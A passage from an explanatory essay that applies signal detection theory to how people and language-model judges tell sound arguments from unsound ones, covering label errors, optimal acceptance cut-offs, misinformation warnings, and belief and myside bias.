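Those percentages are false-alarm rates, so they would also have fallen if the model had simply become harsher. The main measure rules this out, because it depends on the order in which the model ranks critiques of the same position, and lowering every score equally does not change the order. Ranking errors fell in all five test splits. The improvement also held up when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised phrases. It may still have relied on features that survive rewording, such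 as the way a critique is organised. Some of the machine-written critiques were chosen for the dataset because earlier model judges had disagreed about them or rated them highly, so the 29% probably overstates how often ordinary weak critiques fool a model.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used the set to evaluate the conceptual reasoning of models they had trained to avoid risk.

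### Experts who disagree and a lenient machine

Without a rubric or discussion, experts can agree much less. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and chose the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, where about 90 would be expected by chance. Experimenters often ask this question, though it is looser than "which argument is better?"

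A language model can agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. For one set of arguments that three experts rated, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.55 between pairs of experts and of 0.45 to 0.47 between a model and each expert. A rank correlation measures only whether two judges put the arguments in a similar order, so it can be high even when one judge is far more lenient than the other.

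Drucker and Mahowald (2026) found in *The Counterexample Game* that people and Claude Opus 4.5 differed mainly in how leniently they judged counterexamples. A language model received a definition, such as "a game is an activity done for fun", and had to invent a case that the definition gets wrong. Five people (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) and Opus then judged 60 of these counterexamples. On average, the people accepted 32% and Opus accepted 60%.

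Everyone accepted the case of a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it, since poker is still a game. Everyone rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away as a counterexample to defining neighbours by "close proximity", because what counts as close depends on the place. They disagreed about children's make-believe without fixed rules, which four of the five people said is not a game. Opus said it is, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, a kind of appeal that adds no strength to an argument under Cooper and colleagues' rubric.

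The published counts are enough to work out the two rates if each person's verdict serves as the label. There were 300 verdicts in all, and Opus disagreed with 108 of them. In 96 of those cases it accepted what the person rejected, and in 12 it rejected what the person accepted. The people accepted 96 times, so Opus had 84 hits out of 96 and 96 false alarms out of 204:

H = 0.88, F = 0.47, d′ ≈ 1.2, c ≈ −0.5

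Opus could tell sound counterexamples from unsound ones fairly well by these standards, but it strongly tended to accept them. The figures are rough because the people disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their pairwise agreement ran from 0.10 to 0.38, while Opus scored 0.42 against their majority verdict. Even so, an experimenter who used Opus's verdicts as labels would call many arguments sound that most experts reject, and a careful reader who rejected them too would seem to be missing sound arguments.

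### Breaking one step

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by making the unsound arguments themselves. They take a sound argument, break one step and change nothing else. The two versions have the same topic, length and style, so a reader who tells them apart has probably noticed the broken step. The Aunt Dahlia critiques are nearly such a pair, since they open with the same sentence and then give different reasons.

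Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, treat a paper's soundness as independent of how convincing it is. They made matched pairs of original and altered versions from 133 published papers. A language model mapped how each paper's findings rested on its conclusions and results, then altered the text to break one of those links. For example, it might turn a correlation into a causal claim, add a result the experiments had not produced, or shrink a reported improvement until the conclusion no longer followed. Each edit had to make the paper less sound, leave its other qualities unchanged and read naturally, and the edits had to be varied.

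As a control, they also made harmless edits, such as switching to British spelling or moving the tables, because automatic reviewers might react to any change in the text. None of the reviewers they tested, all built on models from 2025 or earlier, responded significantly differently to the broken papers than to the harmlessly edited ones.

Matched pairs still need checking. Three researchers examined a sample and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, which leaves about one "unsound" label in ten wrong. They judged 79.4% of the edits to be minimal, so about a fifth may have changed something else that a reader could notice. Their agreement about whether an edit damaged soundness was low, and some disagreements were about whether inserting the word "significant" was enough. The type of flaw also affects d′. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people checking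 an AI's reasoning found omitted steps the hardest flaws to detect. The same readers would therefore get a lower d′ on pairs made by leaving steps out than on pairs made by adding an obvious error.

### What wrong labels do to the measures

Suppose that a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with how readers respond. The arguments labelled sound are then a mixture, and so are those labelled unsound:

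measured H = (1 − e)H + eF

measured F = (1 − e)F + eH

The invented reader using safeguard B had an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.30. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the measured H is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75, and the measured F is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35. The measured sensitivity d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.06 even though the reader's judgments are the same, and c hardly changes.

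Errors of this kind make a real improvement look smaller. The same reader's measured d′ without a safeguard falls from 0.84 to 0.66, and the measured gain from safeguard B shrinks from 0.52 to 0.40. Safeguard A, which only made the reader stricter, still appears not to improve discernment.

Label errors also lower the measured AUC. Suppose 10% of the labels of each kind are wrong. In a random pair with one argument labelled sound and one labelled unsound, both labels are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. In the remaining 18% of pairs, one label is wrong, so the two arguments are really of the same kind and the reader is equally likely to rate either one higher. The measured AUC is therefore 0.10 + 0.80 × the true AUC, which lowers Safeguard B's AUC from 0.83 to 0.77. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) uses the same decomposition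 for AUC in tests of language models.

Labelling errors do more damage when the labeller and the reader make the same mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) treats this case separately from independent errors. Suppose there are 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments, and ten of the unsound ones are so fluent that they fool both the labeller and the reader. The labeller marks those ten as sound, which leaves 110 arguments labelled sound and 90 labelled unsound. A safeguard then teaches the reader to reject those ten and changes nothing else.

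| | True H | True F | True d′ | Measured H | Measured F | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 1.67 |
| After the safeguard | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 1.37 |

The main danger of letting a language model label arguments that language models wrote is that a study could report that a reader has become a worse judge when the reader has improved. Untrained Qwen gave top marks to more than a quarter of the worst machine-written critiques. People may well fall for the same ones, and a reader who learned to reject them would be marked wrong.

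### Using a graded score

Experts rate arguments on a scale, but calculating H and F requires sorting them into sound and unsound. The simplest solution is a cutoff, such as counting arguments that score at least 0.5 as sound. With that cutoff, raters can still disagree. The critique about poverty and freedom received overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, so one rater would have classed it as unsound and the other three as sound. Cooper and colleagues found that strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 were hard to set precisely, and that raters who differed by less than 0.3 in that range sometimes had no concrete reason for the difference.

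Experimenters can instead keep only the arguments with very high or very low scores. This makes the labels more reliable, but the remaining arguments are easier to judge, so d′ will be higher than it would be for the same readers on an ordinary mixture of arguments.

A cutoff can hide differences between models. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), model judges scored how well other models defended their decisions, on a scale from 1 to 3. Counting only a 1 as failure gave most models failure rates near zero, but the models' average scores still differed.

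The alternative is to use the scores directly, by comparing arguments in pairs. Cooper and colleagues take two critiques of the same position and check whether the judge ranks them in the same order as the expert. They weight each mistake by the gap between the expert's scores, so the penalty is 0.02 for reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43, and 0.90 for reversing critiques rated 0.95 and 0.05. This is reasonable because a small gap may be only noise. Without the weights, the share of pairs that a reader orders correctly has the same meaning as AUC, but with many levels of quality instead of two.

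The share of correctly ordered pairs, like AUC, does not show whether a warning has made readers stricter. An experimenter who uses graded scores this way therefore also has to report the average ratings of the stronger and the weaker arguments.

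## When rejecting more arguments is an improvement

Safeguard A, the general warning in the invented example, made the reader stricter but did not change their discernment. It may still have helped, depending on how many of the arguments the reader meets are sound and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose for now that accepting an unsound argument and rejecting a sound one are equally bad. Then only the share of correct verdicts matters. It equals the base rate (the share of arguments that are sound) times H, plus the share that are unsound times 1 − F. If 80% of the arguments are sound, the reader without a safeguard judges 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 74% of them correctly. The table adds two people who never read the arguments.

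| Share of verdicts that are correct | 80% of arguments sound | 20% of arguments sound |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 56% |
| Safeguard A | 64% | 68% |
| Safeguard B | 78% | 72% |
| Accepting everything unread | 80% | 20% |
| Rejecting everything unread | 20% | 80% |

The warning lowers the reader's score by ten points where most arguments are sound and raises it by twelve where most are unsound. It makes no difference when about 53% are sound. Safeguard B, the tool that lists premises, is better than no safeguard at every base rate, because the reader accepts just as many sound arguments and fewer unsound ones. But the reader's cut-off for accepting arguments is in the wrong place for both mixes. Even with safeguard B, the reader scores lower in each column than someone who accepts every argument unread where most are sound and rejects every argument unread where most are unsound.

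### Finding the best cut-off

Take an argument of felt strength x. A reader who accepts it runs the risk that it is unsound, and a reader who rejects it runs the risk that it is sound. Accepting is the better bet when

P(sound | x) × cost of rejecting a good argument > P(unsound | x) × cost of accepting a bad one

By Bayes' rule, P(sound | x) is proportional to the base rate P(sound) times the height of the sound curve at x, and P(unsound | x) is proportional to P(unsound) times the height of the unsound curve there. Substituting these and rearranging gives the rule: accept when the height of the sound curve divided by the height of the unsound curve exceeds

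β* = [P(unsound) / P(sound)] × [cost of accepting a bad argument / cost of rejecting a good one]

The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a sound argument feels this strong as an unsound one does. The first factor of β* is the odds that an argument is unsound before anyone reads it, which are 4 if 20% of arguments are sound and 0.25 if 80% are. The second factor is how many times as bad it is to accept an unsound argument as to reject a sound one.

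Each cost is the difference between the outcomes of a right and a wrong verdict on the same argument. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the four possible outcomes with someone who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. Cycling in the rain has a cost and driving in the rain has a benefit, so the cost of misjudging a wet day includes both the soaking and the lost comfort of the car.

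The rule can be turned into a value of c. For two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at x is exp[d′(x − d′/2)], and x − d′/2 is the distance from the midpoint between the curves, which is what c measures. Setting the likelihood ratio equal to β* and taking logarithms gives

c* = ln β* / d′

Locke and Robinson (2021) give the same formula in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*. (Their β* is correct only if the first subscript on each payoff stands for the stimulus and the second for the response, the reverse of the order they state.) The shortcut requires distributions of equal width, but the likelihood-ratio rule does not. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model* applies the rule with unequal widths to decisions about tinnitus.

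If sound and unsound arguments are equally common and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, β* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best cut-off is the midpoint. A strict cut-off can be best even when most arguments are sound. Suppose 80% are sound, but accepting an unsound argument does eight times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, perhaps because the reader is about to move their savings. Then β* = 0.25 × 8 = 2, and at a d′ of 0.84 the best c is 0.82, much stricter than the cut-off of the reader with safeguard A. At this base rate, safeguard A becomes an improvement once accepting an unsound argument does about 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

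### Why poor judges should trust almost nothing, or almost everything

Since d′ is in the denominator, the best cut-off becomes more extreme as discernment gets worse. With 20% of arguments sound and equal costs, β* is 4 and ln β* is 1.39. This is what the rule recommends for the reader's discernment without a safeguard (and with safeguard A), and for the higher discernment that safeguard B produces:

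| | Best c | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0.84 | 1.65 | 11% | 2% | 81% |
| d′ = 1.37 | 1.01 | 37% | 4% | 84% |

When four in five arguments are unsound, a reader with a d′ of 0.84 gets the most verdicts right by rejecting almost everything, even though this means rejecting nearly nine in ten sound arguments. Even an argument that seems as strong as the average sound one is probably unsound. A sound argument is only 1.4 times as likely as an unsound one to seem that strong, which lowers the odds against it from 4:1 to about 2.8:1. Reading the arguments therefore raises the share of correct verdicts only from 80%, the result of rejecting everything, to 81%. Near-total rejection can be the best policy for someone who judges the arguments poorly and knows that most of them are unsound, so it does not prove closed-mindedness.

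In the second row, the better judge accepts more than three times as many sound arguments, but also about twice as many unsound ones. If a lesson raised a reader's d′ from 0.84 to 1.37 and the reader adjusted the cut-off perfectly each time, experimenters who used only unsound arguments would conclude that the lesson had done harm.

In this setting, rejecting more arguments also improves accuracy more than judging them better does. Moving the unguarded reader's cut-off to the best point raises correct verdicts from 56% to 81%, while safeguard B raises them to 72%. Where 80% of arguments are sound, the best policy is instead to accept most arguments, which at a d′ of 0.84 means accepting 98% of the sound ones and 89% of the unsound ones.

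People tend to move their cut-off too little. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as many points for recognising the high one. With a d′ of about 3.5, the optimal c was −0.4. Participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, and participants with such symptoms averaged 0.05. Judging tones is very different from judging arguments, but Locke and Robinson note that healthy people commonly move their cut-off less than is optimal. A reader who learns that most of the arguments on a website are bad may well keep accepting too many of them.

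### Is lost trust a harm or a correction?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham regard lost belief in true content as a serious harm. They compare it with campaigns that presented mental illness as biological, which reduced blame but also encouraged the belief that it is untreatable. That belief can influence employers and landlords. Their closest case is a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Clayton's team concluded that such warnings "pose a potential hazard". Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and raise the same worry about fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*.

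Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that doubting a truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. Someone who rejects the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may refuse one, whereas people who believe that 5G towers cause the disease vandalise towers. This claim concerns the second factor of β*, and the example is weaker than it looks because it pairs a more harmful rejection with a less harmful acceptance. The opposite pairing is just as easy to find, since someone may refuse a vaccine after accepting a bad argument against it. Base rates are a stronger argument that distrust is harmful.

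Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, made that case with a simulation. They assumed that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, meaning news from outlets known for sharing unreliable stories, and that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Their score rises with each reliable item accepted and falls with each piece of misinformation accepted. They report that ending belief in misinformation altogether would raise the score only about as much as persuading people to accept 61% of reliable news instead of 60%. Using their average values, I calculate that the equivalent increase in acceptance of reliable news is 1.6 percentage points rather than one, but this hardly affects the conclusion. A warning that made people reject even a few more reliable stories in every hundred would lower the score, even if it also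 ended belief in misinformation.

Since ln β = c × d′, the formula for c* can also be used in reverse to find the β* at which an observed c is best. Readers who accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation have a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.14, which is the best cut-off when β* is 1.11. If 5% of the news were misinformation, this cut-off would be best only if believing a false story did about 21 times as much harm as doubting a true one. If the two errors were equally harmful, it would be best only if 53% of the news were false.

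Those acceptance rates come from experiments, though, where false items are often far more common than 5%, and the participants may have adjusted to that. Graham and colleagues noticed that their participants leaned towards rejection before playing any game, and said this was possibly justified because 24 of the 32 tweets were false. A cut-off that works well in an experiment may be much too strict outside it.

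The simulation assumes that believing a false story does as much harm as believing a true one does good, and that 5% of stories are false. Acerbi and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that for every false story, a reliable one could counter it, and that most misinformation seems to have little effect. The 5% figure comes from studies of the United States and Europe and leaves out group chats, memes and people's own posts. There is no reason to expect the same figure for arguments written by AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule will see a very different proportion of unsound arguments from someone who argues with a bot built to sell them an investment, so a single warning for both will probably be wrong for at least one of them.

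By contrast, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people may accept false information either because they cannot tell it from true information or because they accept almost anything. Raising people's threshold for accepting information is a sensible remedy for the second problem, and training them to tell true from false is a poor one. On this view, evidence that an intervention only made people stricter does not show that it failed, because they may have been too lenient before. Research on the inoculation games, they point out, had not established whether this was so. They do insist that no intervention should reduce people's ability to tell true from false.

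This position also assumes that people's c is below c*, which a negative c alone does not establish. The invented reader without a safeguard has a c of −0.42, which is optimal if 59% of the arguments are sound and the two kinds of error are equally bad, even though it looks gullible. Whether a reader is too trusting therefore depends on the share of sound arguments and the harm from each kind of error, as well as on the reader's c.

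Evidence on whether people start out too trusting or too doubtful of news is mixed. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries, found that people were good at telling true from false news. They erred slightly towards doubt, recognising false stories as false somewhat better than true stories as true (a standardised difference of 0.32). Gawronski, Nahon and Ng themselves argue in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* that gullibility is not the main cause of inaccurate beliefs. But most studies in the meta-analysis took their false stories from fact-checking websites. In three studies with 10,170 American participants, which instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, people were worse at telling true from false and erred towards belief. How trusting people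 appear therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the items, and a test using hand-picked bad AI arguments could mislead in the same way.

### Stricter readers or weaker-looking arguments

A higher c does not prove that the reader has moved the cut-off, even though the cut-off in the formula is something the reader sets. The numbers would be the same if every argument had come to seem weaker. The same ambiguity arises when people judge line lengths in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

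Witt and colleagues found researchers overlooking this in several areas of perception. In one experiment, two objects moved towards and then through each other, and a sound played when the objects met made people more likely to report a bounce. The sound changed c but not d′, so the experimenters concluded that it had affected people's decisions and found no sign that it had affected what they saw. Witt and colleagues reply that a change in what people saw would also have changed c and not d′.

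Modirrousta-Galian and Higham apply the point to the inoculation games and suggest what might lie behind each possibility. If the cut-offs moved, the games may have reminded players that many people are untrustworthy, so that they now want more evidence before giving any item a high rating. Players may also have noticed during the test that most items were false, and become stricter for that reason. (This cannot be the whole story, because one study that found stricter ratings used equal numbers of true and false items.)

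If the curves moved, players may have started to see manipulation where there was none. Or they may have correctly learned to recognise the techniques and then found them in true news, since respectable newspapers also use loaded words and polarising coverage. A lesson on emotive language in AI arguments could have the same effect, because sound arguments can be emotive too. Both shifts can also occur together.

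How to get warned readers to accept sound arguments again depends on why they reject them. If they have only raised their cut-off, telling them that a particular source is reliable may be enough to lower it. If sound arguments now look flawed to them, they probably need to learn what a real flaw looks like.

Verdicts alone are not enough to tell the possibilities apart. Witt and colleagues recommend designs that leave little room for changes in the decision rule, indirect measures such as people's actions, and brain imaging. They also note that c reflects only the decision rule if a manipulation can affect just one of the two curves. A general warning, however, affects both sound and unsound arguments.

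Experimenters could ask readers to point to the flaw whenever they reject an argument. If warned readers name more flaws in sound arguments, they have probably come to see those arguments differently. If they reject more arguments without naming more flaws, they have probably raised their cut-off. Asking how many of the arguments they expect to be sound would show whether the warning changed their idea of the base rate. Experimenters could also show readers two equally good arguments, one labelled AI-written and the other human-written, and ask which is stronger. Readers who only demand more of AI before accepting its conclusions should have no preference, while readers to whom AI arguments seem weaker should choose the one labelled human-written. Some might choose it on principle, however, so the comparison would be more convincing if readers also gave their reasons.

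## How agreement with the conclusion changes the judgment of an argument

Real readers accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, whereas the invented reader uses the same cut-off for every argument. Psychologists call this tendency *belief bias* and have mostly studied it with syllogisms, because logic determines which ones are valid. They were debating whether belief changes people's discernment or only their cut-off long before anyone asked the question about AI.

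### Belief bias in syllogisms

These two arguments have the same form:

- No addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No cigarettes are cheap, and some addictive things are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive.

Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014) introduce the subject with a version of this pair of arguments in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*. Neither argument is valid, but the first conclusion is obviously true and the second sounds absurd. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, the first argument's premises would still be true and its conclusion would be false. The same objection applies to the second argument with cigarettes and addictive things swapped.

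In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard gave people syllogisms like these along with valid ones, half with believable conclusions and half with unbelievable ones. People accepted them at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

People accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but equally often when it was believable. Later experiments usually found a weaker version of this pattern, and psychologists concluded that people reason better about conclusions they do not believe. One explanation was that people accept believable conclusions without examining the argument and examine only arguments for unbelievable ones. Another was that people search for a counterexample when a conclusion is unbelievable, which helps them detect invalid arguments.

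Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this conclusion in 2010. The old analysis compares the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F) for believable and unbelievable conclusions. But H − F depends on the cut-off even when discernment is constant, and people use a more lenient cut-off for believable conclusions. In one of their experiments, people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, and 68% and 32% of those with unbelievable conclusions. H − F is therefore 0.25 for believable conclusions and 0.36 for unbelievable ones, which looks like a clear difference in reasoning. The values of d′ are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.94, while c is −0.68 and 0. The remaining gap in d′ disappears if valid syllogisms vary more in strength than invalid ones, as participants' confidence ratings suggested. A single ROC curve with a slope of about 0.82 on z-transformed axes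 then passes through both points. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changes only the criterion.

A change of criterion alone cannot explain the 1983 figures, which give a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones. Careless slips might explain the difference if they kept people from accepting more than about 92% of arguments of any kind.

Klauer and Kellen responded to the challenge with a rival model in which people either detect whether a syllogism is valid or guess. This model fitted the 2010 data better than the signal detection model and implied that belief affects reasoning as well as the response criterion. According to Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Dube's team concluded from simulations that the rival model fitted better only because it was more flexible.

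### The meta-analysis of 22 studies

In their 2018 meta-analysis, Trippas and colleagues tried to settle the question with the original answers from 22 studies, in which people had rated believable and unbelievable syllogisms on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Earlier analyses had mostly pooled everyone's answers, which can distort the result. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1, but their cut-offs are 1.5 and 0. The first accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, and the second accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates, 57% and 28%, give a d′ of only 0.76. If people's cut-offs vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling will make people look worse at judging believable arguments even if they are not.

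The meta-analysis therefore used a *hierarchical* model, which gives each participant their own cut-offs and their own average strength and spread for valid and invalid arguments. It treats the participants in a study as a sample from a larger population, and the studies as a sample of possible studies. It also allows some forms of syllogism to be harder than others. The estimate for a person who answered only a few questions partly uses other people's answers. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from vague assumptions about each quantity and uses the data to narrow them to a range of credible values.

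On average, people told valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether the conclusions were believable or unbelievable. The published sensitivity (d_a) was 0.62 for believable conclusions (95% credible interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). These values leave out the factor √2 in the definition of d_a, but including it gives about 0.89 and 0.96 and doesn't change the comparison. Given the data, a difference within 0.01 of zero was about seven times as probable as it had been beforehand, though the intervals are wide enough to allow a modest real difference. Both valid and invalid arguments seemed 0.5 to 0.65 standard deviations stronger, relative to the cut-offs, when their conclusions were believable, so people were on average more willing to accept them.

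This average hides differences between people. One of the studies also gave 182 participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The 111 people who solved at least one had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, as the older theories would predict. The 71 who solved none had 0.49 and 0.55. The 76 students in the fluency experiment were also somewhat better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions (a d_a of 0.76 against 0.57). Agreeing with a conclusion may therefore lower d′ as well as c in readers who reason well.

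In that experiment, the students' average criterion was −0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.14 for unbelievable ones. The gap was larger among students who did worse on a test of abstract reasoning (−0.80 and 0.26, a gap of 1.06) than among those who did better (−0.41 and 0.01, a gap of 0.42).

### A lower cut-off or stronger arguments?

As with warnings, a change in c does not show whether people moved their cut-off or the arguments came to feel stronger. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, object that researchers had settled this question by assumption, because the usual analysis sets the average strength of invalid arguments to zero for both believable and unbelievable conclusions. If belief strengthens valid and invalid arguments equally, the effect then appears as a change in the cut-off. The analysis can detect an effect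 of belief on argument strength only if belief strengthens one kind of argument more than the other.

They also consider a moving cut-off the less plausible explanation. Most experiments mix believable and unbelievable conclusions in random order, so people would have to change their cut-off from one argument to the next, and memory research suggests that they seldom do.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tested whether a believable conclusion only makes an argument feel stronger or changes the cut-off for accepting it. Forty students judged only syllogisms with believable conclusions, and 39 judged only syllogisms with unbelievable ones. The researchers reasoned that if belief only makes arguments feel stronger, each group would set its cut-off to suit the arguments it saw, and the two groups would accept arguments at the same rates.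 If belief changes the cut-off, the believable group would still accept more. The believable group did accept more, and the effect matched the one they found in 38 students who judged both kinds. The 2019 journal version is titled *Belief bias is response bias*.

The test assumes that people adjust their cut-off to the arguments in front of them. A group that saw only believable conclusions might not have noticed that its arguments seemed unusually strong. If it kept its original cut-off, it would also have accepted more of them. The experiment weakens the claim that people cannot shift their cut-off quickly enough, but it does not rule out that believable conclusions make arguments seem stronger. The difference matters in practice because a reminder to be even-handed is not enough for a reader who finds bad arguments for their own side convincing.

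### When the ROC comes out straight

The case for signal detection in reasoning rests partly on curved ROCs. Trippas, Verde and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT*, found a straight one for arguments that start from an "if" statement. Take the rule "If healthy food gets cheaper, more people will eat it". Four simple arguments use it:

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | Type |
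|---|---|---|---|
| It got cheaper | More people eat it | yes | affirmation |
| More people eat it | It got cheaper | no | affirmation |
| No more people eat it | It did not get cheaper | yes | denial |
| It did not get cheaper | No more people eat it | no | denial |

The researchers counted acceptances of the two valid arguments as hits and acceptances of the two invalid ones as false alarms. A straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in the resulting ROC points, and adding a curve did not improve the fit. As with syllogisms, the points for believable and unbelievable rules lay on the same line. Taken at face value, a straight ROC suggests that signal detection is the wrong model for this kind of reasoning.

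The researchers then separated the affirmation arguments from the denial ones, and both ROCs were curved. People judged affirmation arguments well. Their ROC for denial arguments lay below the diagonal, meaning they accepted the invalid argument more readily than the valid one. The straight line came from averaging good performance on one task with below-chance performance on the other.

Singmann and Kellen reply that this is visible without ROCs, because the acceptance rates already show people above chance on one type and below it on the other. They add that an ROC with the expected shape is weak evidence for the signal detection model. When they fitted the model to the data, it described the straight pooled ROCs better than the curved separate ones. The model can produce nearly straight ROCs when people perform poorly, because a curve close to the diagonal can bend only slightly.

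The shape of an ROC therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model suits a set of arguments. The warning about mixing matters more for AI arguments because they contain many kinds of flaw. A d′ near zero could mean that readers notice none of the flaws, or that they reliably catch one kind and are reliably fooled by another.

### Myside bias in judgments of news

News headlines produce a similar pattern, with political loyalty in place of believability. *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, by Gawronski, Ng and Luke, reports four experiments with 2,423 participants, with Democrats and Republicans recruited in roughly equal numbers. In the first, each person saw 30 true and 30 false headlines without their sources. Half of each set favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans, so a headline congenial to one group was uncongenial to the other. Some participants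 judged whether the headlines were true, and others said whether they would share them.

The researchers calculate d′ and c separately for congenial and uncongenial headlines, and define partisan bias as

partisan bias = c(uncongenial) − c(congenial)

This value measures *myside bias*, the tendency to accept arguments or claims more readily when they agree with one's existing views. A value of 0 means that a person applies the same criterion to headlines they like and headlines they don't. A positive value means that headlines the person likes need to seem less true to be accepted. Truth sensitivity is measured as the average of the d′ values for the two groups of headlines.

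In the first experiment, partisan bias was strong, but people told true from false equally well for congenial and uncongenial headlines. Across the four experiments, how well people told true from false was almost unrelated to how much they favoured their own side, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.17 for judgments of truth. In another experiment, encouraging people to think more carefully made them better at telling true from false but did not reduce their partisan bias.

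Gawronski and colleagues then tested whether partisan bias or truth sensitivity better predicts who believes false headlines. To avoid predicting a number from itself, they calculated both measures from half of the headlines and used them to predict acceptance of the false headlines in the other half. In every experiment, people with a larger partisan bias believed more congenial false headlines and fewer uncongenial ones. Truth sensitivity was a weaker and less consistent predictor. The difference is not simply due to one measure being noisier, because both combine the same four z-values with equal weight. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022), in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, also found that myside bias and partisanship explained susceptibility better than analytical thinking did.

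More recent work reports three measures instead of two. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, separate truth sensitivity from myside bias and from a person's overall threshold for calling anything true. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use the same three measures to examine how 15 individual differences relate to believing false information.

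Myside bias is not always a mistake. An argument that is sound in the logician's strict sense has a true conclusion, so someone with good evidence against the conclusion has good evidence that something in the argument is wrong, even before finding the flaw. Participants in the syllogism experiments could not justify their bias this way, because the instructions told them to assume the premises. Readers of AI arguments often can, though only as far as their earlier views are well founded. Researchers disagree about whether partisan bias reflects this sort of reasoning or a wish to protect one's political identity. Gawronski and colleagues tested both accounts by boosting or threatening participants' self-image, but the results matched neither account's prediction.

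### Two cut-offs behind one average

In an invented example, a reader judges 400 AI arguments, 200 with conclusions the reader welcomes and 200 with conclusions the reader dislikes. Each group contains 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments.

| | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome conclusions | 86 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 0.98 | −0.59 |
| Unwelcome conclusions | 46 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
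| All arguments pooled | 132 of 200 | 68 of 200 | 0.82 | 0 |

The reader accepts more than half of the unsound arguments for welcome conclusions and rejects more than half of the sound ones for unwelcome conclusions, but these opposite biases cancel out in the pooled c. The myside bias is 0.59 − (−0.59) = 1.18. The pooled d′ is too low, for the same reason as when two people with different cut-offs were averaged. Calculating d′ separately for each kind of conclusion and averaging the results gives the correct value of 0.98.

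The distortion gets worse if sound arguments tend to support one side. Suppose that 80% of the sound arguments have welcome conclusions and 80% of the unsound ones have unwelcome conclusions. The same reader now accepts 78% of the sound arguments and 22% of the unsound ones, and the pooled d′ is 1.54. If the proportions are reversed, the reader accepts 54% and 46%, and d′ is 0.20. The same reader could therefore look very discerning or almost unable to judge arguments, depending only on which side the experimenter gave more of the sound arguments. Experimenters need to balance conclusions against readers' prior views, so that sound and unsound arguments have welcome conclusions equally often.

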